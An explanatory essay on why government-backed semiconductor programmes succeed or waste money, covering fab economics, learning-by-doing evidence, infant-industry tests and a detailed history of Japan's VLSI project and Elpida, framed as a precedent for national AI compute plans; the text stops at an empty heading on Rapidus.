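# Why state-led semiconductor projects succeed or waste money, and what this implies for national AI compute plans

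## What is a state-led chip project, and what counts as success?

A state-led semiconductor project is a programme in which a government tries to build or keep a domestic chip industry by funding it, organising it or protecting it from foreign rivals. Economists class such programmes as industrial policy, meaning measures that change relative prices or steer money towards chosen activities in order to shift what an economy produces in the long run. The practice is as old as the industry. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) report in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that the American military bought 72% of the integrated circuits produced in 1965.

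From the 1970s other governments tried to catch up. Japan brought its computer makers together in the VLSI project, Korea backed its chaebol (family-controlled conglomerates such as Samsung), and Taiwan formed companies out of a public laboratory. The United States responded to Japan with SEMATECH, a research body. China set up an investment vehicle, the Big Fund, in 2014. In 2007 and again in 2013, India offered to pay part of the cost of a chip plant. The results range from TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, to plants that were never built. Governments now planning AI compute, the installed computing power used to train and run AI models, face many of the same choices, so the chip programmes are an obvious precedent.

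### Making a chip

A chip is a network of tiny switches, called transistors, on a small piece of silicon. Engineers design the network with specialised software. A factory, or fab, then builds it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across in a modern plant. One machine projects the pattern onto the wafer with light, a process called lithography. Other machines etch material away, lay down thin films, implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity, and polish the surface flat. The cycle repeats through hundreds of steps. Finally, technicians test the wafer, cut it into separate chips and seal each one in a package.

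Some chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield largely decides whether a fab makes money, because a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates the lifetime average cost of a wafer in an established type of Taiwanese fab at roughly $3,000. If such a wafer holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $12 at a yield of 50% and less than $7 at a yield of 90%. Yields rise as a fab gains experience, which economists call learning by doing.

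Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node and named after a length, which was given in microns in the 1970s and 1980s and is now given in nanometres. Newer nodes have smaller lengths. Shrinking the width of the lines on a chip by 30% roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, because each one then takes up about half the space (0.7 × 0.7). According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, node names below about 14 nanometres reflect marketing and changes in transistor design as much as any measured length.

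What a fab makes matters as much as its node. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, is a commodity. Buyers can swap one maker's chip for another's of the same capacity, such as 64K or 4M, so sellers compete on price. Of the 79 fabs in the OECD's database that can make commodity memory, more than 88% make nothing else. A government that pays for one of these is in effect betting on the price of memory alone. Logic chips, which process data, are far more varied, and many of the firms that sell them own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first company to work only as a foundry.

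### Why fabs cost so much and age so fast

According to Quartz (2026), the cost of a fab rose from about $4 million in the early 1970s to roughly $14 billion by 2015, doubling about every four years. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) puts the cost of a leading-edge plant in the 2020s above $20 billion. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5-nanometre node and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres.

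Machines account for 70% to 80% of a chip plant's cost, according to an analysis cited by Quartz. The newest lithography systems, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, sell for about $380 million each. The share spent on machines varies from plant to plant. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports a filing that sets aside $14 billion for tools, or 62% of the total.

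Chipmaking equipment loses value quickly. Firms that open a fab while its node is new sell at the highest prices, and they keep running the plant for years after they have written off the equipment. A latecomer to the same node gets lower prices while still paying for its tools, and competes with fabs that have had years to improve their yields. Slow construction adds to this disadvantage. The McKinsey Global Institute finds that plants in Taiwan and mainland China usually begin production 12 to 16 months after construction starts, against about 24 months in Europe and the United States. A chip programme's success therefore depends heavily on timing, and its budget alone is a poor guide to its chances.

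### The instruments, and who bears the loss

Governments have several ways to put money into this business, and they divide the risk differently.

- A research grant pays for work whose outcome nobody can promise. If the work fails, taxpayers lose the grant and the firm loses whatever it added.
- A consortium is a body in which competing firms jointly pay for and share research, usually with public money on top. Members and taxpayers lose in proportion to what each put in.
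- A public laboratory develops or imports the technology itself, and then moves staff, know-how or a whole plant into a new company, a spin-off. Taxpayers carry the entire loss until the spin-off; after that the company's shareholders do, the state among them if it kept a stake.
- A cheap loan leaves the firm owing the money, so its owners lose first. The lender, often a state bank, loses whatever a bankrupt firm cannot repay, and taxpayers cover the interest discount in any case.
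- State equity makes the government a part-owner, which loses alongside the other shareholders and gains alongside them too.
- A plant subsidy covers part of the cost of building and equipping a fab, through a grant or a tax break. Taxpayers lose that part and the firm loses the rest.
- Protected or public demand guarantees customers, through tariffs, import limits or government orders. Local buyers bear the loss in dearer or worse chips, or the public budget does when the state is the buyer.

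Real programmes mix these, and the proportions matter more than the labels. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 normally limits federal spending to $3 billion a project, which is 15% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Germany's support for a recent TSMC-led plant comes to about half of the announced investment. If both projects failed in the same way, German taxpayers would bear a much larger share of the loss than American taxpayers.

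### Four tests of success

When an official or a historian calls a chip programme a success, the word can carry any of four meanings.

A programme passes the technical test if it meets its engineering goal, such as a working chip at a given node by a given date. This test is the easiest to check if somebody wrote the goal down beforehand, but it does not measure cost.

A project passes the market-share test if a firm that took part won a lasting place in the world market. That place has to last through several nodes and at least one price slump, since a lead at a single node can vanish within a few years.

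A project passes the survival test if its firm keeps operating without support. This is hard to judge. An old fab can cover its running costs for a long time because the money to build it has already been spent, so a better test is whether the firm can finance a new fab without support. Support can also continue without appearing in a budget, as when a bank does not ask for a loan to be repaid.

The net-benefit test compares the programme with its counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. B₁ and C₁ are the country's benefits and costs with the programme, and B₀ and C₀ are those without it, all in today's money. The programme passes if (B₁ − C₁) − (B₀ − C₀) is greater than zero. Benefits include profits and wages above what the same people would have earned elsewhere. They also include spillovers, which are knowledge that one firm gains and others use without paying.

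An invented case shows how much the results of these tests can differ. A government gives a firm called Norchip $3 billion towards a $5 billion DRAM fab, and private investors supply the other $2 billion. The engineers reach the planned node on schedule, so the project passes the technical test. It passes the market-share test because Norchip takes 8% of the world market and holds it for fifteen years, through several upgrades. Over its life the fab earns $4 billion after running costs, twice what the private investors put in, so they are delighted.

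The country has done less well. It spent $5 billion to earn $4 billion, plus perhaps $0.4 billion in spillovers from engineers who trained at Norchip and left for other local firms. If the government had stayed out, the investors would have turned their $2 billion into $2.2 billion in another business, and taxpayers would have kept $3 billion to spend on things worth $3 billion to them. Compared with that, the country lost $0.8 billion, or (4.4 − 5) − (5.2 − 5), which Norchip's sales and share price alone would not show.

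The net-benefit test is weak because nobody can observe B₀. TSMC, for example, is applying for a property-tax break on the Texas plant in Downing's report. According to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026), the company told the state that the break is essential to its decision and that Arizona, where it already has fabs and suppliers, remains a serious alternative. A company seeking a tax break has a strong incentive to call it decisive. Even if the claim is true, B₀ depends on whose benefits are counted. Without the tax break, Texas may lose a fab, but the United States may still get much the same fab in Arizona.

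Economists also disagree about the benchmark. A 2019 OECD study of 21 chip firms compared each firm's yearly profits with the return a private investor would require, to estimate how much state shareholders had subsidised it. Goldberg and colleagues object that yearly profits make any young fab look bad, because the spending comes before the returns. They also argue that a state fund backing many firms may expect most to lose money and a few to make up the losses, so only the whole portfolio gives a fair result. Both objections are sound, but an evaluator who accepts the second can no longer cite one famous winner as proof that a programme worked.

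### When security is the aim

Some governments want chips for reasons that have little to do with profit. Bown and Wang cite 2021 figures in which TSMC made 92% of the world's chips below 10 nanometres and Samsung made the other 8%. A Chinese blockade could cut off most of that supply. The same year, a shortage of much simpler chips stopped car factories in the United States and Germany. A government may reasonably pay to reduce such risks, as a household pays for insurance.

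In the net-benefit test, security is another benefit, equal to the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the damage the programme would prevent. Suppose that losing foreign memory chips would cost Norchip's country $20 billion, and that the fab could prevent a quarter of that damage. The $0.8 billion loss is then worth bearing only if the chance of a cut-off during the fab's life is above 16%.

When the goal is security, the other tests change too. A project no longer has to survive without support, just as an army is not expected to fund itself. The technical test becomes stricter, because the fab must be able to make the chips the country would run short of, and a DRAM plant cannot switch to processors in an emergency. Domestic production can also be interrupted. In February 2021, a winter storm brought down the grid around Austin, Texas, shutting Samsung, Infineon and NXP plants and deepening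 the chip shortage. The project should also cost less than other ways to get the same protection, such as a stockpile or a contract with an ally. Security can therefore justify a programme that lost money, but only if the government can name the chips it feared losing, since the same argument could otherwise excuse any loss.

### The six programmes

The dates for Japan and the dollar amounts for TSMC and SEMATECH in the table come from Bown and Wang. The descriptions of the Korean plan and Taiwan's laboratory are based on Goldberg and colleagues.

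| Programme | Dates | Public money | Instrument | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: VLSI project | 1976–79 | About ¥30 billion | Consortium of domestic firms | Pool research and avoid duplicate spending |
| Korea: support for the chaebol | From the 1977–81 five-year plan through the 1980s | Spread over many budgets, with no single total | Cheap loans, a public research institute, an industrial estate, a protected home market | Move the electronics industry beyond assembly |
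| Taiwan: spin-offs from ITRI, a public research institute | Mid-1970s to 1987 | US$100 million towards TSMC, with the laboratory's funding on top | Public laboratory and spin-offs, state equity | Acquire chip technology and pass it to private firms |
| United States: SEMATECH | From 1988, at first for five years | US$100 million a year | Consortium of 14 firms | Share the research costs that some thought were holding the industry back |
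| China: Big Fund | From 2014 | About RMB 139 billion in 2014, RMB 204 billion in 2019 and RMB 344 billion in 2024 | State equity | Self-sufficiency and technological leadership |
| India: two rounds of incentives | 2007 and 2013 | 2007: 20–25% of a plant's capital cost; 2013: 25%, plus interest-free loans | Plant subsidies | Get chip fabs built in India |

These sums are hard to compare because they measure different things. India's percentages cost the treasury nothing until somebody builds, whereas SEMATECH's money was paid out every year. The Big Fund bought shares that it may later sell, and its total leaves out what Chinese provinces spent separately, which Goldberg and colleagues could only estimate roughly from press reports. Fabs have also become much more expensive, so the older sums look smaller than they were. SEMATECH's first five years of federal money would not pay for two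 of ASML's newest machines.

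## Why might subsidising chip production pay off?

The main economic case for subsidising chip production is that firms learn by doing, mostly by improving their yields. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that experience can bring that share below 10%. This cuts the cost of a working chip by almost nine-tenths, so a firm that already has high yields can sell at prices that would ruin a newcomer. A subsidy might keep the newcomer in business until its yields improve, though the country will not necessarily get its money back.

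### The learning curve

Economists usually write the relationship as

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Q is the number of chips a firm has made so far (counted singly or in millions), c₁ is its unit cost when Q equals 1, and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate, each time. A learning rate of 22% corresponds to a b of about 0.36.

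Suppose a new entrant has made one million chips and its unit cost is now $10, while a foreign rival has made eight million. The rival has doubled its cumulative output three more times, so if each doubling cuts unit cost by 22%, its unit cost is 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78, or about 47%, of the entrant's. That is $4.75, even if the two firms have identical machines and equally good engineers. If the rival sells at $5, the entrant loses $5 on every chip, and without outside money it will probably close before it has learned much.

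The gap narrows if the entrant can learn from the rival, for instance by hiring its engineers or buying from the same toolmakers. Irwin and Klenow measure a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of other firms'. Replacing Q with that sum gives the following costs.

| Value of a rival's chip as experience, compared with one's own | Entrant's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Rival's cost as a share of the entrant's |
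|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.00 | $4.75 | 47% |
| One-seventh | $7.61 | $4.72 | 62% |
| One-third | $6.28 | $4.68 | 75% |
| The same | $4.55 | $4.55 | 100% |

A firm that is behind benefits far more from spillovers than the leader does, because it has more to learn. A latecomer may therefore need less help than the first row suggests.

### The tests of Mill and Bastable

The argument for protecting a young industry until it has gained experience goes back to Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List in the early nineteenth century. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) sets out the conditions that two later economists attached to it. John Stuart Mill required that protection be temporary and that the industry then survive without it, which resembles the survival test. Charles Francis Bastable added that the total benefits must exceed the total cost of the protection,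 which resembles the net-benefit test.

Suppose the entrant learns nothing from its rival, makes three million chips a year and sells them all at a steady $5 each. The government covers the entrant's losses.

| Year | Average unit cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.45 | −$7.3 million |
| 2 | $5.46 | −$1.4 million |
| 3 | $4.66 | +$1.0 million |
| 4 | $4.17 | +$2.5 million |
| 5 | $3.84 | +$3.5 million |
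| 6 | $3.59 | +$4.2 million |

The firm passes Mill's test in the third year, when it starts to make money unaided. Bastable's test is harder to pass because the losses come first, and money today is worth more than the same sum later. Over six years the profits exceed the losses by $2.5 million before discounting. Discounted at 5% a year, the net gain falls to $0.6 million, and at 10% it becomes a loss of $0.8 million. If buyers move on to a newer chip after five years, the plan loses money even without discounting.

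Assuming a steady price also favours the entrant. *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986 working paper; final version 1988) gives the average price of a 16K DRAM as $8.53 in 1978 and $2.06 in 1981. If the price fell by only 10% a year, the entrant would lose money in all six years and fail Mill's test as well. A subsidised firm's learning has to cut its costs faster than the price falls, and the price falls partly because its rivals are learning too.

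### Who keeps the learning?

Learning by doing does not justify a subsidy if the firm keeps everything it learns. The owners bear the early losses and collect the later profits, as they would with a new machine. If they can raise money at 5%, the plan is worth $0.6 million to them and they will fund it themselves. If capital costs 10% because other projects of similar risk earn that much, they will reject the plan, and the government should too. Goldberg and colleagues argue more generally that a firm that captures all the benefits of learning already produces the socially best amount, unless there is another market failure.

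Foundries seem to treat early losses as an investment. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that if foundries had ignored how current output affects future costs, the typical wafer price between 2004 and 2019 would have been about 9% higher in Taiwan and about 2% higher in Japan.

Spillovers can justify a subsidy for a project that loses money. Suppose capital costs 10%, so the plan loses $0.8 million, but engineers who leave the entrant save other local firms $2 million in today's money. The country gains $1.2 million, but no private investor would fund the project because the entrant cannot charge those firms. A subsidy of $0.8 million would cover the loss. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that a protected industry might repay the community even though no private capitalist could expect to recover the initial outlay. If the savings go to firms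 abroad instead, however, taxpayers have paid to train the entrant's competitors.

The other standard justification is capital-market failure. A bank can seize a bankrupt chipmaker's machines but not its engineers' knowledge, so it may refuse to finance two years of losses even when the plan is sound. Suppose the loan's risk justifies 5% interest, but banks ask for 10% because they cannot judge the plant's chip yields. The government could then lend at 5% and expect, on average, to be repaid in full. This works only if officials judge the plan better than the banks did, since banks sometimes refuse because the plan is bad.

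### Taking profits from foreign rivals

Strategic trade theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, gives a reason for subsidies that does not depend on spillovers. When an industry is so costly to enter that only a few firms survive, those firms may earn more than a normal return. A government can use subsidies to try to move some of that profit to its own country.

Suppose a new type of chip will earn $100 million for a single maker, but two makers would each lose $10 million. A foreign firm and a home firm are both considering entering. The home government promises its firm $15 million if it enters. The home firm now makes money whether or not the foreign firm enters, so it enters. The foreign firm knows this and stays out, because it would lose $10 million by entering. The home country gains $100 million, since the subsidy only moves money from its government to its firm. But if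 the foreign government makes the same promise, both firms enter and each country loses $10 million.

A protected home market can have a similar effect. Guaranteed sales at home move local firms down the learning curve, which lowers their costs on exports as well. American chipmakers believed that Japan had done this, and Baldwin and Krugman simulated the 16K memory market from 1978 to 1983 to see how much protection could have mattered.

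The model has six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Each firm decides at the outset how much capacity to build, and its yield then rises with the number of batches it has processed. Baldwin and Krugman took the learning rate, transport costs and buyers' response to price from earlier studies. They had no data on production costs, so they estimated them from prices by assuming that every firm broke even. American firms held 88% of their home market and 72% of third-country markets, but only about 13% of Japan's. The model reproduces the 13% figure only if Japan had a hidden import barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff.

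The next run removed Japan's barrier. Without a protected home market, no Japanese firm entered, and a seventh American firm did. The average price fell from $1.47 to $1.30 in the United States and $1.37 in Japan, and both countries were better off. Protection had thus made Japan an exporter, but it cost Japanese chip buyers more than Japanese producers gained. In a further run, where each country shut out the other's chips, both were worse off than when only Japan had a barrier.

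The finding that Japan lost depends a good deal on the break-even assumption. If firms earn no more than a normal return, there is no extra profit to capture, and the same is true in any real market that new firms can enter freely. The finding that protection was decisive is shakier. Under the usual economic assumption about how firms compete, the model had room for only about two firms, but about fourteen made the chip. Baldwin and Krugman had to assume unusually gentle competition to fit the others in. They suggest they may have overstated the advantage of size, in which case protection mattered less. They also left out any benefit to later chips, and Japan went on to dominate the next generation, the 64K. Irwin and Klenow later tested for that benefit and found no statistically reliable sign that experience with 16K chips had lowered the cost of making 64K ones.

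### How fast do chipmakers learn, and who else benefits?

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms across seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M, between 1974 and 1992. Firms keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. All makers of a given DRAM face the same market price, and in a standard model of competition the firm with the larger market share must have the lower cost. The size of the cost difference depends on how strongly buyers respond to price.

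The learning rate, the fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles, averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 29% across chips. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one more. Firms still learned more from their competitors' combined output than from their own, because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm. They learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Experience with one generation clearly lowered costs in the next in only two of seven cases, and a generation lasted three to five years, so the gains from a subsidy would soon have expired.

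These results are less firm than the averages suggest. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for costs that fall simply with time, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to 1%. They also note that some of the apparent spillover may be knowledge that firms traded or paid for, through joint ventures or recruitment, in which case the firms that supplied it would not need a subsidy to compensate them.

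Later studies of memory chips partly agree with these findings. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. A firm's own experience again mattered most, and whether a competitor was foreign again made little difference, but learning carried over strongly from one generation to the next. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a study of DRAM, allows for firms that make several generations at once. As a result, it finds slower learning, most of it early in a chip's life.

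The best evidence on this century's foundries comes from the February 2026 version of the study by Goldberg and colleagues. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries for wafers, and left out memory. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for firms without fabs. Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices, adjusting for local wages and each chip's complexity.

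The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which kinds of learning the model allows. If a foundry can learn only from its own output at the same node, the rate is 4.5%. Adding its experience at other nodes raises the rate to 12.4%, and adding the output of foreign foundries raises it to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%. China's prices at the 90-nanometre node show why. Chinese foundries entered below the prices of Taiwan and Japan, and their prices then fell slowly. A model without learning across borders treats the slow fall as slow learning, while one that includes it treats the low starting price as the result of knowledge gained from the pioneers. In the fullest model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign one, but there are so many foreign wafers that foreign experience probably matters more in total.

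A government could also create a low starting price by subsidising the first years of production. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, although they note that every follower country in their data entered at a low price. Because their survey records only the country where each wafer was made, they treat each country as a single firm and cannot tell whether foundries learn more from other domestic foundries than from foreign ones. A government would most want to know this before paying for spillovers at home. Irwin and Klenow could test it directly and found no difference.

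The evidence for rapid learning is thus much stronger than the evidence for subsidies. Some of the benefit of a subsidy goes to foreign producers, and lower prices help chip buyers everywhere. A country can also receive learning spillovers without paying for them, if foreign firms are willing to share what they know.

### Which firm, which product, and when to stop

None of these models helps a ministry choose between applicants. Baldwin and Krugman assume that the Japanese firms are identical, and a learning rate is an average over many firms that doesn't show how they learn. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that costs fall because of deliberate work on yields, not volume alone. Firms also lose some of what they learn when they move a process to another plant. Two firms with the same output can therefore end up with very different costs, yet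 receive the same amount from a per-wafer subsidy.

Choosing which chips to subsidise is also difficult. A subsidy achieves more if experience with one generation of chips carries over to the next. Experience seems to carry over weakly for DRAM, strongly for EPROMs and to some extent for foundry work. Economists measured these differences years after governments had chosen what to subsidise, and they cannot measure them for a chip that nobody has yet made in volume.

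Melitz shows that the subsidy on each chip should never exceed the gap between the industry's current cost and the cost at which it will settle, and that it should end when learning ends. If the entrant's cost will settle at $3.50, the subsidy should be at most $6.50 a chip when the cost is $10, and at most $1.16 by the third year. These ceilings are probably too high, because the model assumes that knowledge spreads freely among domestic firms and never crosses the border, and Irwin and Klenow's evidence contradicts this.

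Officials would also have to know the firm's present cost and predict its final one. The firm knows its present cost far better than they do, and as long as the payments depend on that figure, it has a reason to report that it is still learning. Every new node also brings back low yields and high costs, so a firm that has received support for ten years can truthfully say that its newest fab is still learning.

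## Did the VLSI project win the memory market for Japan?

Japan's VLSI project avoided two problems of production subsidies. The government paid for research, so officials did not have to estimate any firm's cost per chip, and the money stopped after four years. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms led the world in DRAM, and American and European governments were setting up their own research consortia. But the Japanese firms were already close behind the leaders when the project began, and they had other advantages.

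### A response to IBM

In the early 1970s IBM, which dominated the world computer market, was planning a new line of computers called the Future System. Around 1975 a rumour reached Japan that these computers would use 1M DRAMs, memory chips with 64 times the capacity of the 16K chips that the best firms were then developing. Japan was also opening its computer market to imports under American pressure. IBM had already abandoned the Future System by March 1976, when Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba formed a research association with two joint ventures they owned. They named it after very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the packing of a great many transistors onto one chip.

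The project cost about ¥73 billion, of which the government paid ¥29 billion (40%), according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. Yasuo Tarui, who directed the project's joint laboratory, gives the best inside account of how the firms spent the money in his memoir, *超ＬＳＩ共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み* (2020).

Tarui also chaired the ministry committee that had to choose the research topics. The stronger firms feared that rivals would take their know-how, and some members proposed little more than buying expensive foreign machines and meeting occasionally to evaluate them. Tarui suggested instead that the joint laboratory do only work that was "fundamental and common". The laboratory took on all the research into drawing finer patterns and growing better silicon crystals, and a small part of the work on processes, testing and devices. It did no chip design, because design was closest to the firms' products.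 SHMJ's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes about 100 researchers from the five firms working full time in space leased from NEC.

Every firm wanted to lead the work on patterning. Tarui gave three of the five firms a laboratory each and placed two researchers from every other firm in each laboratory, so that all five saw all the results.

The joint laboratory is the project's famous part, but Tarui puts its share of the budget at just over a tenth, which would be about ¥8 billion. The rest paid for work in the laboratories of the firms and their joint ventures, including work on the practical technology for making a 1M DRAM. Most of the project was therefore subsidised company research, which the firms did not share with all their rivals.

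The joint laboratory's clearest results were in equipment and materials. It ordered steppers from Nikon and Canon, which are lithography machines that expose a wafer one small area at a time. Both companies turned them into products and, by Tarui's account, supplied almost the whole world market in the 1980s. The laboratory also developed machines that use electron beams to draw masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. It measured warping and tiny defects in wafers from five Japanese suppliers and reported its findings to each. These gains lasted longer than Japan's lead in memory, and Japanese firms still make more than half the world's wafers. But toolmakers sell to anyone, so foreign chipmakers could buy much of the technology the project had developed.

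### The ministry's evidence

METI credits the project with making Japan's technology for fine patterns the most advanced of its time. It also reports that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and that products using the project's results sold for more than ¥2.2 trillion in the five years from 1983.

The market shares cover all chips, so they do not measure Japan's success in memory. They also do not show when Japan gained share. Tarui describes a chart on which Japan's share was slightly lower in 1980, when the joint laboratory closed, than two years earlier. It passed 40% in 1985. Research usually takes a few years to reach the market, so this pattern fits the ministry's account, but it would also fit any other cause that took effect around 1980.

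Some of the later rise in Japan's share came from the exchange rate. Analysts usually compile market shares in dollars, and a dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 but only about 130 in 1988. If every Japanese price had stayed fixed in yen, that change alone would have raised a 37% share to 52%. The actual effect was smaller because memory chips sold at world prices in dollars.

The sales figure is more useful, though it includes what the firms would have sold without the project. The project cost 3.3% of the ¥2.2 trillion in sales, or about 4.7% if the money had otherwise earned 5% a year for seven years. It therefore passed the net-benefit test if it produced extra profits and other gains worth roughly a twentieth of those sales. This is quite plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that the project won the market.

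METI also argues that Japan achieved this cheaply. It estimates that subsidies to the five firms and the association between 1973 and 1984 were at most 0.3–0.5% of sales, compared with 1.3–4.1% for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. Japanese companies did not have to report subsidies separately, so the ministry used the miscellaneous income in their accounts. This can include money unrelated to the state, which makes the estimate too high, but it excludes cheap loans and government orders.

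The comparison with China is a bigger problem, because Hitachi and Toshiba also sold products ranging from power stations to refrigerators. If chips made up a tenth of a firm's sales and all its subsidies went to chips, subsidies worth 0.4% of total sales would equal 4% of chip sales, near the top of the Chinese range.

### What the firms had without the project

The five firms had developed 16K DRAMs by about 1976, too early for the project to have helped. They took the lead with the next generation, the 64K, which went into volume production around 1980. The joint laboratory's work on patterning was aimed at later chips. Subsidised research in the firms' own laboratories may have helped with the 64K, but nobody has shown how much.

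They also had public help from NTT, the state telephone monopoly, which began its own VLSI programme in 1975 with three of its main suppliers, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu. In 1991, Tarui and the leader of the NTT project shared a prize for their part in developing VLSI, awarded by a foundation chaired by NEC's honorary chairman. An estimate of the association's effect that includes everything that followed also includes NTT's contribution.

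The firms' size and structure probably mattered at least as much. They made computers, telephone exchanges and televisions, and so used many of their own chips. When chip prices fell, they could draw on money from their other divisions and from banks that had lent to them for decades. Most American memory makers were smaller and sold little except chips. Many of them cut investment in the recession of 1975 and then ran short of capacity for 16K chips when demand recovered, which gave Japanese firms an opening. Japanese chips were also good, and Tarui recalls that an American company's tests found them the most reliable. Baldwin and Krugman's simulation suggests that a sheltered home market may have mattered too.

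The project probably still led to finer patterns and better tools sooner, and made Japan's lead broader and longer. But Japan would probably have taken the lead anyway, at least in the 64K generation. At a reunion in 1990, the association's managing director told his former staff that they could consider the project a success because he had never heard anybody say that it had failed.

### Which consortia worked?

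One case cannot show how much a consortium adds, but Japan went on to sponsor many more. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, collected every joint company research project with government involvement that began between 1980 and 1992, in all industries. They had usable data on about 145. Research takes years to affect a large company's costs, so they counted patents in each consortium's field before, during and after it, and compared members with similar firms that had not joined.

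Consortium members patented more than comparison firms, but much of the difference came from which firms joined. In a consortium's first year, its members were already applying for about 60% more patents in its field, even after adjusting for past patents and research budgets. A year is too short for joint research to have had that effect. When Branstetter and Sakakibara instead compared each firm with its own record, the gain shrank to about 5%, measured by patents granted in the United States, though it was still statistically significant and lasted.

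Branstetter and Sakakibara also found that the members' gains levelled off or fell as the typical consortium was ending, and then grew again. Until 1990 the consortium owned most patents that came directly out of its research, so a firm that made a useful discovery had a reason to wait until the consortium ended before patenting it. They suspect that firms did this.

Consortia achieved more when members worked on similar technologies, which the study measured by comparing their earlier patents. They achieved less when members sold the same products, although this result was weaker. A firm gains little from cheaper production if its closest rivals get the same savings, because competition then forces them all to pass the savings on to customers. Projects closer to basic research did better, according to a survey of the companies' research managers.

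The VLSI project began too early to be in the sample, but it had all three features. Its members had similar skills and were fierce rivals in memory chips, and Tarui's rule, which seems to have been a good one, kept the joint laboratory to basic work. Even so, a 5% increase in patents is much smaller than a near-doubling of world market share, and a patent count does not show whether anybody used the inventions.

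### The 1986 agreement

In 1985 DRAM prices collapsed, and most American makers, including Intel, left the business. American chip companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping (selling abroad below cost), and the United States government threatened trade sanctions. The two governments signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. Japan agreed to stop the dumping and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan.

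To enforce the first promise, the American government set a minimum price for each Japanese firm, equal to that firm's costs plus a profit margin. This was a strange rule for an industry in which firms' costs fall as they gain production experience. Under it, a Japanese firm like the last section's new entrant would have counted as dumping in its first year. Japan's ministry also pressed firms to cut output, which no firm had reason to do alone, since its rivals would have taken its customers.

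DRAM prices, which normally fall every year, rose in 1988, and American computer makers ran short of memory. The agreement accounts for only part of the rise, because demand was also recovering, but it worked much like a cartel that the two governments policed. Japanese firms earned large profits, and their share of the chip market peaked that year.

Firms from other countries also gained, because the minimum prices did not apply to them. Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the DRAM business, and Korean newcomers could sell just below the Japanese price while still learning. Tarui writes that Korea's share began to rise quickly in 1986.

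The second promise took longer to keep. A side letter to the agreement mentioned a foreign share of more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, and a new agreement in 1991 set the end of 1992 as the deadline. Foreign firms reached 20% only in the final quarter of 1992. Tarui remembers a manager saying that Japanese companies could meet the target by buying American chips and throwing them into the Pacific on the way home.

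Tarui blames the VLSI project for much of this conflict. The association announced its results in Japanese newspapers but refused visits to the joint laboratory, and it stopped him from describing the laboratory at a conference in Washington in 1977. He argues that this made Americans more suspicious, and that the ministry then did not dare to start another project on chip devices for 16 years. Tarui directed the laboratory, so he may overrate the project's importance. The 1985 slump gave American firms enough reason to complain, although the project gave them an obvious example of state help and later a model for SEMATECH.

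### Why later consortia and Elpida did not restore the lead

Japan returned to chip consortia in the mid-1990s. Selete, which chipmakers formed in 1996, tested tools for larger wafers, and a government programme called MIRAI worked on new materials and processes from 2001. By then, a lack of common technology was no longer the Japanese firms' main weakness. Korean and Taiwanese companies could buy much the same tools, partly because the VLSI project had helped toolmakers.

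Cost had become the main problem in memory. Japanese firms had learned to make DRAMs that would last for decades in large computers, but the growing market was for cheap personal computers that owners replaced after a few years. Tarui was astonished to hear that Micron needed only about half as many masks as Japanese firms to make a DRAM. Using fewer masks means fewer rounds of processing, which lowers costs and leaves fewer chances to ruin a chip. A consortium can develop a better stepper, but each company decides how many processing steps to use and what quality of chip to sell.

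NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses around 2000 to form Elpida, which was meant to fix the problem of scale. Mitsubishi Electric's DRAM business followed in 2003. Tarui says the parent companies wasted the early years dividing management posts between themselves. An outsider, Yukio Sakamoto, took over at the end of 2002 and raised Elpida's market share until 2009. That year, after the financial crisis had cut memory prices, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of Elpida's shares.

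The rescue did not protect Elpida from the rising yen. A chip that sold for one dollar brought the company about 118 yen in 2007 but only 80 yen in 2011, a third less, while many of its costs were in yen. Elpida went bankrupt in February 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. It failed the survival test, but its main plant, in Hiroshima, still makes DRAMs for Micron.

### Rapidus

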